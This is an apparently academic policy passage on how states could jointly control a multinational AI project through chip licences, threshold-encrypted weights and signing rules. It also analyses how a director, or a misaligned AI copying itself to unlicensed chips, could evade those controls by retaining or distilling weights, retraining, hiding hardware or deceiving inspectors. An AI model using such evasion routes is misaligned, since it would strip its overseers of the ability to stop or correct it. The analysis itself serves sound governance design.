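An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole lock on that device. Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the lock over thousands of tiny "security blocks" inside the AI chip. Each block checks licences independently and does a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip produces errors.

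An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. The blocks hold only public keys, so an attacker who scanned one would find no secrets.

Petrie would mix several designs on each chip in case one had a flaw. Some would use cryptography that should resist quantum computers, and others would use no cryptography. In the designs without cryptography, the block and the authority share a secret list of 10,000 random bits. To renew permission each month, the block sends 50 positions in the list and the authority replies with the bits there. After 100 renewals, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the list, and would on average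 have to guess 25 of the next 50. Those 25 bits have 2^25 (about 34 million) possible combinations, and trying them all would take just over a year if the block accepted one guess per second. No advance in mathematics would shorten that, but the states would have to keep the lists secret.

In the main design, the public keys are wired permanently into the chip, which makes them very hard to alter but also fixes the list of signers. A founder that left the project would keep its vote on every chip already made, and a new member would get a vote only on later ones. Dalrymple's adjustable quorum would allow the list to change but would be easier to tamper with.

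Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. MacAskill's founders would need to meet a more ambitious goal, defeating a state that openly attacks chips in its possession.

### What exists so far

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. He rated control of training runs by several parties as speculative and found no prototype of it. He judged that off-switches built into chips still needed research and development. The 2024 memo's goal was to have convincing flexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype, which measures a chip's power use. This could help a guarantee processor detect what the chip is doing, but much more would be needed for several states to control the chip jointly.

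Some of the parts are already commercial products. Ansari points to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its cards in 2021. Petrie (2024) thinks a basic licence check would probably be simpler than that restriction, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. He estimated that a first working version on existing chips would take three months and a more robust one six. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, but it accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so the company would have to cooperate.

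Better hardware will take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG chips would displace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if one started now. A joint AI body could move faster because it would need to replace only its own chips. It could also require the feature in its orders, and a buyer of a million chips would have more influence over a manufacturer than most regulators do.

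Legal interest in such mechanisms has come largely from American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs them, asked for technical proposals, including ways to stop chips from being combined into clusters large enough to train powerful models. Petrie suggested that chip owners who installed licensing firmware could keep easier access to future purchases, and that manufacturers might be allowed to sell to otherwise prohibited customers.

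If Washington alone issued the licences under an export rule of this kind, it could switch off the body's chips in all nine countries, while the other founders could switch off none in the United States. Ansari considers sovereignty the main objection to remote shutdown in general, since many states would not accept that much power in one place. Sastry and colleagues add that criminals or a misaligned AI system could use the mechanism to disable important computers. Requiring several signatures helps with both problems, but somebody would have to build that requirement into the chips before the body bought them.

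### How the licences would hold up against the body

An occupier with unlimited access to the chips would probably break some of the locks. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what it would cost per chip. That cost matters more for locking chips than for keeping the weights secret, because a thief can copy the weights after opening one device, but a state that wants to use the seized computing power has to open thousands.

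If the United States had 100 teams that could each unlock one chip per day, unlocking all 500,000 chips in the American half of the project would take nearly 14 years. But the first day's work would unlock enough chips to run 12 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Licences would therefore severely limit how much AI the occupier could run, but they would not stop it from running some.

A director who turned against the members would have more trouble, because opening that many chips would take equipment and many people willing to keep quiet. The director's best chance would be to mislead the states in reports so that they kept renewing the licences.

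#### Older chips

If the body began with ordinary chips, the states could not stop them by withholding licences. These chips would matter less as the body added new ones that all required licences. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's computing power will increase tenfold in two years. If the body's computing power grew at that rate, the old chips would provide only a tenth of its total after two years. That is still more than a small founder hosts in an equal split of MacAskill's plan, and it would be enough to run many copies of a model. The founders could retire the old chips or put them where a reliable host could cut the power.

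Member states could also restrict the model weights to chips that need a licence to run, since withholding a licence would not stop an AI system that had copied itself to chips that don't need one.

#### One flaw in every chip

The calculation about teams of technicians assumes that an attacker has to open the chips one at a time. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could let an attacker unlock them all at once. The states could sign a fix, but the body's staff would have to install it, and they would have no reason to if they were the ones using the flaw. An expiry date would eventually force them to install it, unless the flaw also let them bypass the expiry check.

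Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly find such a flaw and then refuse to sign the update that fixed it. It would be free of the rules while everyone else's chips still obeyed them. In their simple model of two rivals, an agreement holds as long as

(value of winning the race) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to cheat wins) < 1,

where 1 is the value of keeping the agreement. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, neither side gains by cheating unless its chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. An agreement that relies on inspection alone keeps this chance closer to 50%, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects the cheating. Locked chips slow that response. A joint AI body would be in a similar position if the United States found a way to free the chips on its soil while those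 of its partners stayed locked.

This is a good argument for Petrie's mixture of security blocks, since a flaw in one kind would leave the others working. It is also a reason for host states to keep the ability to cut the power by hand.

#### The people who hold the signing keys

A thief who stole enough of the states' signing keys could issue licences forever, and the chips would accept them. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Losing the keys would be just as serious, because chips that nobody could license would never work again. The states would want backup copies in several places, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

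Frequent renewals make the keys harder to protect. A set of rules that lasts three months needs one signature from each approver, which officials could give at a ceremony like ICANN's. But if a million chips each had 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks, and every block needed its own licence once a day, each signing state would have to produce 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 per second. Only machines could do this, and they would need constant access to the key.

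Automatic signing also brings back a burden that licences were supposed to remove, because an official would have to turn the signing machine off to stop the chips. A government that did nothing would be giving its consent. To prevent this, each state could set its own machine to stop signing unless officials met every week to renew its permission. The body's chips could then have short licences, while someone in each capital would still have to decide regularly whether to keep them running.

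## How many states must agree to run the system and how many can stop it

In any threshold scheme, the number of holders who must act together also determines how many can stop them. If six of nine founders must sign a licence or help decrypt the weights, any four can block it by refusing, because only five remain. For n holders and a threshold of k, the smallest blocking group is n − k + 1. Founders who raise the threshold to prevent misuse therefore also make the system easier to stop, deliberately or by accident.

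*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares multi-signature control of training runs to distributing a veto. The comparison is exact only if every holder must sign. If six of nine states must sign, a state that wants to block a run needs three others to refuse as well.

### One threshold, two risks

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting each state's share, and getting one share doesn't change the chance of getting another. There are 84 ways to choose six states from nine, so the chance of getting exactly six shares is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, or 0.28%. Including the chances of getting seven, eight or nine, the total is about 0.3%.

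Suppose instead that each state has a 20% chance of refusing, or of having lost its share, when the body needs it. The system stops if four or more states refuse or have lost their shares, which has a probability of 8.6%. The table shows both calculations for other thresholds.

| Threshold | States that can block | Attacker gets enough shares | Too many states refuse or lose shares |
|---|---|---|---|
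| 3 of 9 | 7 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.00005% | 87% |

The 20% figure is an illustration. It is probably too high for a government losing 32 bytes and could be too low for a government refusing to sign during a trade dispute, but the pattern holds for other values. With a six-of-nine threshold, the founders accept a much higher risk of stoppage than of misuse, which seems right for a body that might build superintelligence. If its chips cost $20.6 billion and last five years, a day's stoppage wastes about $11 million, whereas a successful seizure could be permanent.

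The founders can set different thresholds for different actions. In the flexHEG design Petrie and Aarne describe, different types of update could need approval from different parties. The founders might require agreement from seven states to decrypt the weights for a new data centre but only five to renew the weekly licence, so that a few absent officials don't stop the work.

If the chips run on a licence that seven of nine states must renew, any three states can stop the chips by refusing to renew it. The 30% off-switch in the multi-sovereign proposal would also take three of the nine.

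### When the holders fail together

The 0.3% figure depends on the nine offices failing independently. If they all used the same software, as Benaloh and colleagues say election trustees typically do, one flaw could expose every share.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds a method that works on all nine offices, and that otherwise each office has a one in nine chance of being compromised. Each office's overall risk is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so an auditor who inspected the offices one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that the attacker gets six shares is now 10%, more than 30 times as high as before, and raising the threshold to nine would hardly reduce it.

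Joint failures have a smaller effect on the risk of a stoppage. If each state's 20% chance of being unable or unwilling to help includes a 10% chance that something such as a network failure cuts off all nine states at once, the probability of a stoppage rises only from 8.6% to 11%.

Money spent on making the offices different from each other may therefore do more good than a higher threshold. The Five Eyes countries among MacAskill's founders already share intelligence, so an attacker who got into a system that all five used might collect five shares, one short of the six needed. If the five chose to act together, they could block a decryption but would need one more state to carry one out. The other four founders could also block one. With a threshold of five, the Five Eyes could decrypt the weights without any of the other four, which is a better argument for six than any of the percentages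 in the table.

### When a state loses its share

If four of the nine states lost their shares, every model encrypted with the key would become permanently unreadable, whereas states that only refused to help could later change their minds.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, declared its 2025 officer election void because one of three trustees had lost their share of the key needed to decrypt the result. The election used Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. All three shares were required, so that no two trustees could read the votes on their own, and only two were uploaded. In its announcement of 21 November, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The trustee resigned, and IACR started a new election with the same candidates, which was to run until 20 December.

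For future elections, IACR chose a threshold of two out of three and a written procedure for trustees. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, the risk of another void election falls from 14% to 0.7%. But two trustees can now read the ballots together, which the old rule prevented. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reported the change, and readers immediately noticed this weakness. One suggested three out of five instead, which would stop any two colluding trustees from reading the ballots and survive the loss of any two keys, but would require two more trustees.

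The cryptographers could hold their election again, but a joint AI body that lost its key would have to repeat a training run that might have cost billions of dollars, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. Keeping such a copy would defeat the purpose of the key.

Member states can keep backups in case a share is lost. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a copy of one share is less dangerous than a copy of a whole key, since a thief would still need several shares. In one scheme they describe, three trustees sit at a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them have all three keys. They also warn that the organiser of an election has a strong incentive to secretly keep copies of everyone's keys, because the public will blame the organiser if a volunteer loses one. The director of a joint AI body would have the same excuse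 for asking the states to deposit spare shares at headquarters.

A safer method is to replace lost shares quickly. The remaining holders can give a state a new share without reconstructing the key, as long as enough of them are left. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of losing its share in any year. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance that four or more shares are gone is about 0.7%. If the states check every year and replace any missing shares, the chance of losing four in the same year at some point in the decade is about 1 in 80,000. Until a state gets its new share, its absence counts as a refusal, so only three others have to refuse to block a decryption.

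### MacAskill's votes and MacAskill's key

Under MacAskill's proposal, any two-thirds of the founding states, or six of the nine, can together decrypt the weights. The United States doesn't have to be one of them, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. A group without the United States could run the model on the half of the compute outside American territory.

The United States has a much stronger position in the body's votes. Major decisions, including deploying a model, need two-thirds of the votes, and the other members have at most 48%, so the United States can block them. Six founders could still decrypt and run a model whose deployment the United States had lawfully blocked. This is deliberate if the key is meant as insurance against American defection, but American negotiators would be unlikely to miss it.

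The founders could give the United States a matching veto over the key by handing out 12 shares, four to the United States and one to each of the others, with a threshold of nine:

- The United States and five others have nine shares, which is enough.
- The United States and four others have eight.
- The eight smaller founders together also have eight.

Decryption would then require six founders, including the United States. An American government that had seized the data centres would still need five partners, so the protection against it would be as strong as before. But the system would be less reliable. If each state has a 20% chance of refusing or losing its share, the chance of a stoppage rises from 8.6% to 24%, mostly because the United States could now cause one alone by refusing or losing its share.

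The votes and the key could also conflict because Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the main proposal's rule that six founders must agree to major decisions. If the American share of the votes reached two-thirds, the United States could by itself order the release of a model's weights. Four other founders could still refuse to decrypt them, but they would be defying a valid decision by their own body. It would be much better to put the six-founder rule in the treaty than to rely on the key to enforce it.

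The draft also counts amending the treaty and enforcing the agreement as major decisions, so the United States could block any vote to enforce the agreement against itself, with or without the six-founder rule. The other founders' power to withhold decryption or a licence matters most in this case, because they can use it without winning a vote.

### Who approves new rules

Aarne and Petrie compare several arrangements for chips that accept new rules only when enough states sign them. They prefer a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign every change. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. Because any approver can veto a change, nobody can use the rules to pursue a private political goal.

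Requiring unanimity for new restrictions can make the system less safe, because a restriction takes effect only when the approver least worried about the risk agrees. A larger group takes longer to agree and is more likely to include someone who isn't worried at all. Unanimity has the opposite effect on licence renewals. If every state must sign before the chips may keep working, the most cautious state can stop them by refusing.

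The main alternative is a supermajority, in which states may have different numbers of votes and even a large company might bargain for some. Aarne and Petrie worry that the majority could use its votes against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that state uses, or by forcing it to share its technology. A major state would therefore demand enough votes to block a change alone. They give that number as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change, but it should be n − k + 1. If a change needs six of nine votes, a state with three can't block it, because the other six are enough to pass it.

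Some states might want a supermajority because it can restrain a member that is becoming too powerful. Governments may accept this if they don't know whether they will one day be restraining another member or being restrained themselves.

If negotiations over new rules fail, a smaller number of approvers, perhaps a majority, could extend the current ones before they expire. Alternatively, states could deliberately keep the veto, so that AI development continues only as long as every major party consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most practical if the veto applied only to chips used for AI research, while those that serve hospitals and businesses kept working under fixed rules. They also mention operating licences that need a signature from only one of several states.

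Applied to nine founders with one vote each, these arrangements give very different powers to stop the body:

| Arrangement | Signatures for new rules | Signatures to keep the chips running | States that can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no extensions | 9 | 9 | Any 1 |
| Unanimity, with extension by a majority | 9 | 5 | Any 5 |
| Six-of-nine supermajority, no extensions | 6 | 6 | Any 4 |
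| Licence valid with any one signature | Set separately | 1 | All 9 together |

Aarne and Petrie designed the extension rule for an agreement between states, where the danger is that one state shuts down the others' industry. In a joint AI body, the power to shut things down is the safeguard, and the extension rule weakens it. The Five Eyes could keep the chips running under old rules indefinitely, even if the other four founders objected. The last arrangement in the table would barely restrain the body, because eight members could never stop it if the ninth stayed loyal to it.

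### Hostage-taking and secret signatures

If approval must be unanimous and cannot be extended, any approver can refuse to sign as the expiry date approaches and demand concessions. The others must then give in or lose the use of their chips. This threat is most effective when it comes from the state that needs the chips least.

Extensions reduce this problem without removing it. If two of only three approvers must sign an extension, any two can still refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome such leverage if it were used to demand stricter safety or a fairer division of the benefits. However, the two approvers could use the same leverage to make bad demands.

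If an extension is too easy to sign, one approver could use it to avoid new rules. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after an accident, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Its chips cannot detect that newer rules exist, so they keep operating under the old ones.

The number of states that have to cheat depends on how many must sign both the new rules and an extension. If new rules need six signatures out of nine and an extension needs five, passing both takes eleven signatures from nine states, so at least two states must sign both. If an extension needs only one signature, one dishonest state is enough. A higher threshold for extensions makes secret signing harder, but it also lets fewer states hold the system hostage by refusing to sign.

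Aarne and Petrie suggest two other defences. Chips could prove to the other states which version of the rules they are running, and could block any return to an earlier version. A dishonest state might then claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and use them in a hidden data centre. It could also delay installing stricter rules until every other state had installed them, and for a while it would be the only one able to break them.

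The other defence keeps each approver's signing key inside a sealed processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting documents. The details still need research. A joint AI body could arrange proof from the chips more easily than rival states could, because it has a list of its own chips and its members can send inspectors to count them. If a batch of chips were missing, that would be a reason to stop renewing.

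### Freeing one's own chips and locking everyone else's

A state that had secretly freed its own chips could block the update that fixed the flaw. Worse, it could refuse to sign renewals for the other states' chips, so that its rivals lost their computing power on the expiry date.

If the United States freed the half of the chips on its soil from the licence system and stopped signing renewals, a six-of-nine rule would still let the other eight founders renew the licences for theirs. To shut those chips down, the United States would need three other founders to stop signing too. If it held four of the 12 shares in the licence system, however, its refusal alone would switch off the other half of the project. The founders could reasonably give the United States a veto over decrypting the weights, which it would want so that others couldn't run a model without it, but they should not give it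 a veto over the operating licences.

The extension rule helps here too. If approval must be unanimous but any five states can extend it, the other eight could keep their chips running, though they couldn't change the rules to repair the flaw that the Americans had used. Licences for individual chips are better still, because the eight could renew only their own, although that wouldn't affect chips already free.

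### When cheating pays

Whether a state would try any of this depends on what it expects to gain. In symbols, the condition for a stable agreement in the two-rival model that Aarne and Petrie use is

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the risk of catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the first cheater's chance of winning. In the earlier example, U(W) was 1.5 and P(doom) was 0.1, which gave a limit of 0.74 on P(W|D).

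If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit on P(W|D) at 10% risk | Threshold as printed | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | 83% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 67% | 33% |
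| 2 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 25% | 75% |

The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth less, the printed formula makes agreements look more fragile than they are. If it is worth more, the formula can make them look more stable than they are, which is dangerous. For example, if winning is worth 3 and the risk of catastrophe is 40%, the printed formula implies that no state should ever cheat, but a state with a 60% chance of winning would gain by cheating. The error doesn't affect the 74% example.

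The result depends more on another assumption, that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to 61%, because a failed gamble is less bad.

A state that is already ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement and a value of 1.5 for winning, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. States that are behind could offer it better terms, as MacAskill in effect does by giving the United States 52% of the votes.

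### When the body is the one that cheats

All of this describes two states that can each build AI, so that either can answer cheating by joining the race.

If the director of MacAskill's project stopped obeying its members, they could withhold shares, licences and electricity. They could not start an equal race, because they would have promised not to train frontier models and the project would have the best models and engineers. The director's chance of winning would therefore depend almost entirely on how well the withholding worked.

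The values would also differ, because a state that keeps the agreement remains a prosperous country, while a director who keeps it may just finish a five-year term and retire. If taking control were worth ten times as much to the director as keeping the agreement, and the risk of catastrophe were 10%, the limit on the director's chance of success would be 1 ÷ (10 × 0.9), or 11%. For an AI system that didn't regard a human catastrophe as a loss, the P(doom) term would disappear and the limit would be 10%. The body's safeguards might therefore have to keep the chance of a successful takeover below about one in ten, whereas an agreement between two states can tolerate a cheater with a 70% chance of winning.

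Suppose the director had to deceive six of the nine offices into signing, and had a 40% chance of fooling each one. If every office sent its own inspectors and reached its own judgement, the chance of fooling six or more would be 10%, right at the limit. If all nine relied on the same report from the director's staff, a lie that fooled one would fool them all, so the chance would be 40%.

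## Whether the body could replace what the states withhold

A director who could not fool six offices might still be able to act without their signatures. The body could keep working despite its members' refusal if it had another copy of the model and chips to run it on that no state controlled. Some substitutes would be ready the same day, while others would take years to build.

### Copies kept from before the split

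The quickest substitute is a copy of the weights made before the states split the key. In MacAskill's plan, the contractor is the most likely source. If the project hired Anthropic or OpenAI, the company would bring models it had trained earlier on its own servers, and no state would hold a share of a key to those models.

The founders could make the contractor encrypt its old models with the joint key and delete the originals. But nobody could prove that no copies remained, because an engineer might have made one at any time. Limiting who can read new models is easier. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on securing weights, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. After the Snowden leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions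 about sensitive data. The founders could apply the same rule to opening a saved copy of the model, with the second person coming from a member state.

A retained copy falls behind as the body trains better models, but its owner can improve it with further training. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In the second main stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. So a body that had kept an old pretrained model might make it much stronger without pretraining again.

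### Distilling the model while it runs

Distillation means training a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing one. The body could do this while the states still allowed the original to run, and keep the student outside the key scheme. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a teacher model with 671 billion. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for the same small model trained by reinforcement learning instead. On a coding test, the student scored 57% and R1 66%. These tests have short answers that a computer can check, so they are weak evidence that a student would inherit the ability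 to carry out long research projects, the skill a rebellious director would most want.

The training would take very little computing power. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the whole set would have 4 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Eight B200 chips could do that in a day or two. MacAskill's treaty requires approval above 10^27 operations, more than a million times as many.

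The states could limit the model's outputs, but a limit that protects the weights would not prevent distillation. If the data centre's outgoing line carried only one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to copy out, but 4 billion tokens of text, at four bytes each, would take 16 days. A stricter limit would soon interfere with the body's ordinary work. A body that answered 10 million questions a day would produce 800,000 answers in under two hours.

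Sealed servers could encrypt each answer so that only the customer could read it, which would keep the body's staff from collecting answers unless they posed as customers. Nevo knows of no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract sensitive information from it. He contrasts this with cryptographic keys, which someone can use 100 million times without revealing them.

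### Training the model again

The body could also repeat the training. Its engineers would know the method, and it would probably still have the data, which may matter more than the method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that training had become 12 times as efficient through better data and 3.7 times as efficient through better models. The founders could encrypt the training data too, but engineers need to use it constantly.

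If the states withheld only the key, the body could start retraining the model at once on all its chips. A run that originally took 100 days would take at most 100 days the second time. If the states also withheld chips, the body would have to wait for better methods or train for longer.

Let r be the factor by which the computing power needed for a given ability falls each year, and f the fraction of the body's compute that the states withhold. After t years, the body needs 1/r^t of the original computing power, and it has 1 − f. It can repeat the run in the original time once the two are equal, which gives

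t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(r).

With r = 3, withholding half the compute delays the body by 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

| Compute withheld | r = 1.9 | r = 3 | r = 4.5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% (one small founder) | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 days |
| 50% | 13 months | 7.6 months | 5.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |

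Estimates of r vary this widely partly because people measure different things. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9 per year, but they tested only small pretraining runs. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, put overall progress nearer 4.5 than 3 when it included reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining. The multi-sovereign proposal discussed earlier multiplies a threefold gain in training by another threefold gain afterwards to get about 10.

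#### What the formula assumes

The table overstates the delay because the formula assumes that the body waits until it can finish a run in the original time. The body would lose less time by accepting a longer run. With half its chips, it could immediately start a run that would have taken 100 days and finish it in 200, a delay of 100 days instead of 7.6 months. With a tenth of its chips and r = 3, its best plan would be to wait about a year for better methods and then train for eleven months, a delay of 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

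It also assumes the body gets no new chips. If its stock grew tenfold in two years, as in the earlier examples, the yearly gain would be a factor of about 3 × 3.2 = 9.5, and withholding half would delay the body by less than four months. States that switch off data centres therefore also need to stop chip deliveries.

Aarne and Petrie point out that more efficient methods usually also help those with the most compute, who are therefore likely to stay ahead. If the states used the withheld chips to train their own models, the body might remain a year or two behind them. If nobody else were training models, as MacAskill intends, the body would only have to reach a fixed level of ability, that of its own last model.

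Finally, the formula treats r as independent of f, although a body with fewer chips might find improvements more slowly. Some methods help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A body that no longer had enough chips for the larger run would lose most of that gain.

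#### OpenAI's record and AI-led research

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining record of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

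That slope can't be used as r, because larger training runs also lower the loss. The slope may not last, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a larger supply of chips at about the same time. This explanation would not reassure the member states much, because a joint body might have a similar backlog of unused research when they refused to cooperate, and could recover faster than any yearly average implies.

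More direct evidence about AI-assisted research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

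If efficiency research also went twice as fast, r would rise from 3 to 9 and every delay in that column would halve. The body would make up for losing half the compute in 3.8 months, and for losing 90% in about a year. At 2.9 times the old pace, it would make up for losing 90% in less than nine months.

However, AIs that do research need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that they could still appear later. A body left with a tenth of its chips would reach these bottlenecks sooner. If losing the chips halved the speed of its research, that would cancel out the doubling from AI, and the delay would again be 2.1 years.

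#### Bans and limits on training

A ban on training outside the project would not stop a director who already ignored the members, but the director would have a harder time finding a company or government to do the training elsewhere. MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations would have to fall each year to remain as strict. If the operations needed to train a given model fall by a factor of r = 3 each year, a model that needs 9 × 10^27 operations today would fit within an unchanged limit in two years.

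A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken in this way. Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A lab at the limit would then have a reason to use more reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes, and could spend the pause looking for better training methods. A joint body could do both with a model it had kept.

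### Finding chips elsewhere

The body could run one copy of its model by having a front company rent a single eight-chip server from a commercial cloud provider. It would need 500,000 chips to replace the half of its compute that the eight smaller founders host, and that many chips are much harder to hide.

Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and their machines, with random inspections of each. It would begin with a census based on the chip makers' sales records. They expect the census to find nearly all existing chips easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them. It could not rule out secret government data centres. They would probably exempt gaming cards because registering them would not be worthwhile, even though these cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. A determined body could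 therefore collect enough hardware to run a distilled model, but probably not enough to train a frontier one.

The registry would have to become stricter over time. If inspectors looked only for clusters of 10,000 or more unregistered chips, then with r = 3, a cluster of about 1,100 could do the same training two years later.

#### Why chip production spans several states

Building chips independently would be much harder than renting them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59.

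Those few companies are in different countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan. The memory comes largely from South Korea and many of the specialised chemicals from Japan. ASML in the Netherlands is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, whose mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Each company has spent decades refining a process that others find very hard to copy, so even the United States can't make a frontier chip without help.

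Money would help the body most in buying capacity at factories that already exist. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity. AI chip production could therefore double fewer than three times before it needed more factories. Until then, a rich customer could outbid the makers of phones and cars. Strong AI could also design better chips, reduce the number of faulty ones and get more work out of old hardware.

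The body could not quickly replace a lithography machine. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring into full production, and it needs land, electricity, machines and permits, any of which a government can refuse. Capable robots might eventually shorten the work, but they too would need factories and materials.

A chip embargo is weak because it takes effect slowly. Suppose the body's chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread. After four years without deliveries, it would have a fifth of them left. But if training efficiency tripled each year (r = 3), training would be 81 times as efficient by then, so the remaining chips could train a model that would have needed about 16 times the original stock when the embargo began. Redwood Research similarly guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did.

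#### Keeping the supply chain divided

The founders could preserve this dependence by agreeing that neither the body nor any single member may own every step of production. For example, they might forbid the body from buying a chip maker, or keep lithography and memory production out of the countries with the largest data centres.

This would go against what many governments are doing, since the United States, Japan and the European Union all subsidise chip factories at home so that they depend less on others. Members would also give up protection against a war or an earthquake that stopped the only supplier of a part. MacAskill's founding group excludes Taiwan, where the most important factories are, so the members would need the cooperation of a government with no vote in the project. Keeping an existing division is probably easier than restoring a lost one, but the division would have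 to last for many years to be of any use.

### Usable copies for the member states

The members could obtain a substitute for themselves instead of trying to block every one. Aarne and Petrie describe how a developer could share a model with other states' sealed chips. Each state could use the model privately but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take the model back.

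If their hospitals and ministries had a copy that kept working, governments could refuse to cooperate with the body with much less harm to themselves. They could also use the model to check the director's reports. But a state with its own working copy wouldn't need five others to help it decrypt one, so the split key would restrain the members less. The copies would also become outdated unless the body shared each new model. Chips could block a new model from running until the other states had received it, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime.

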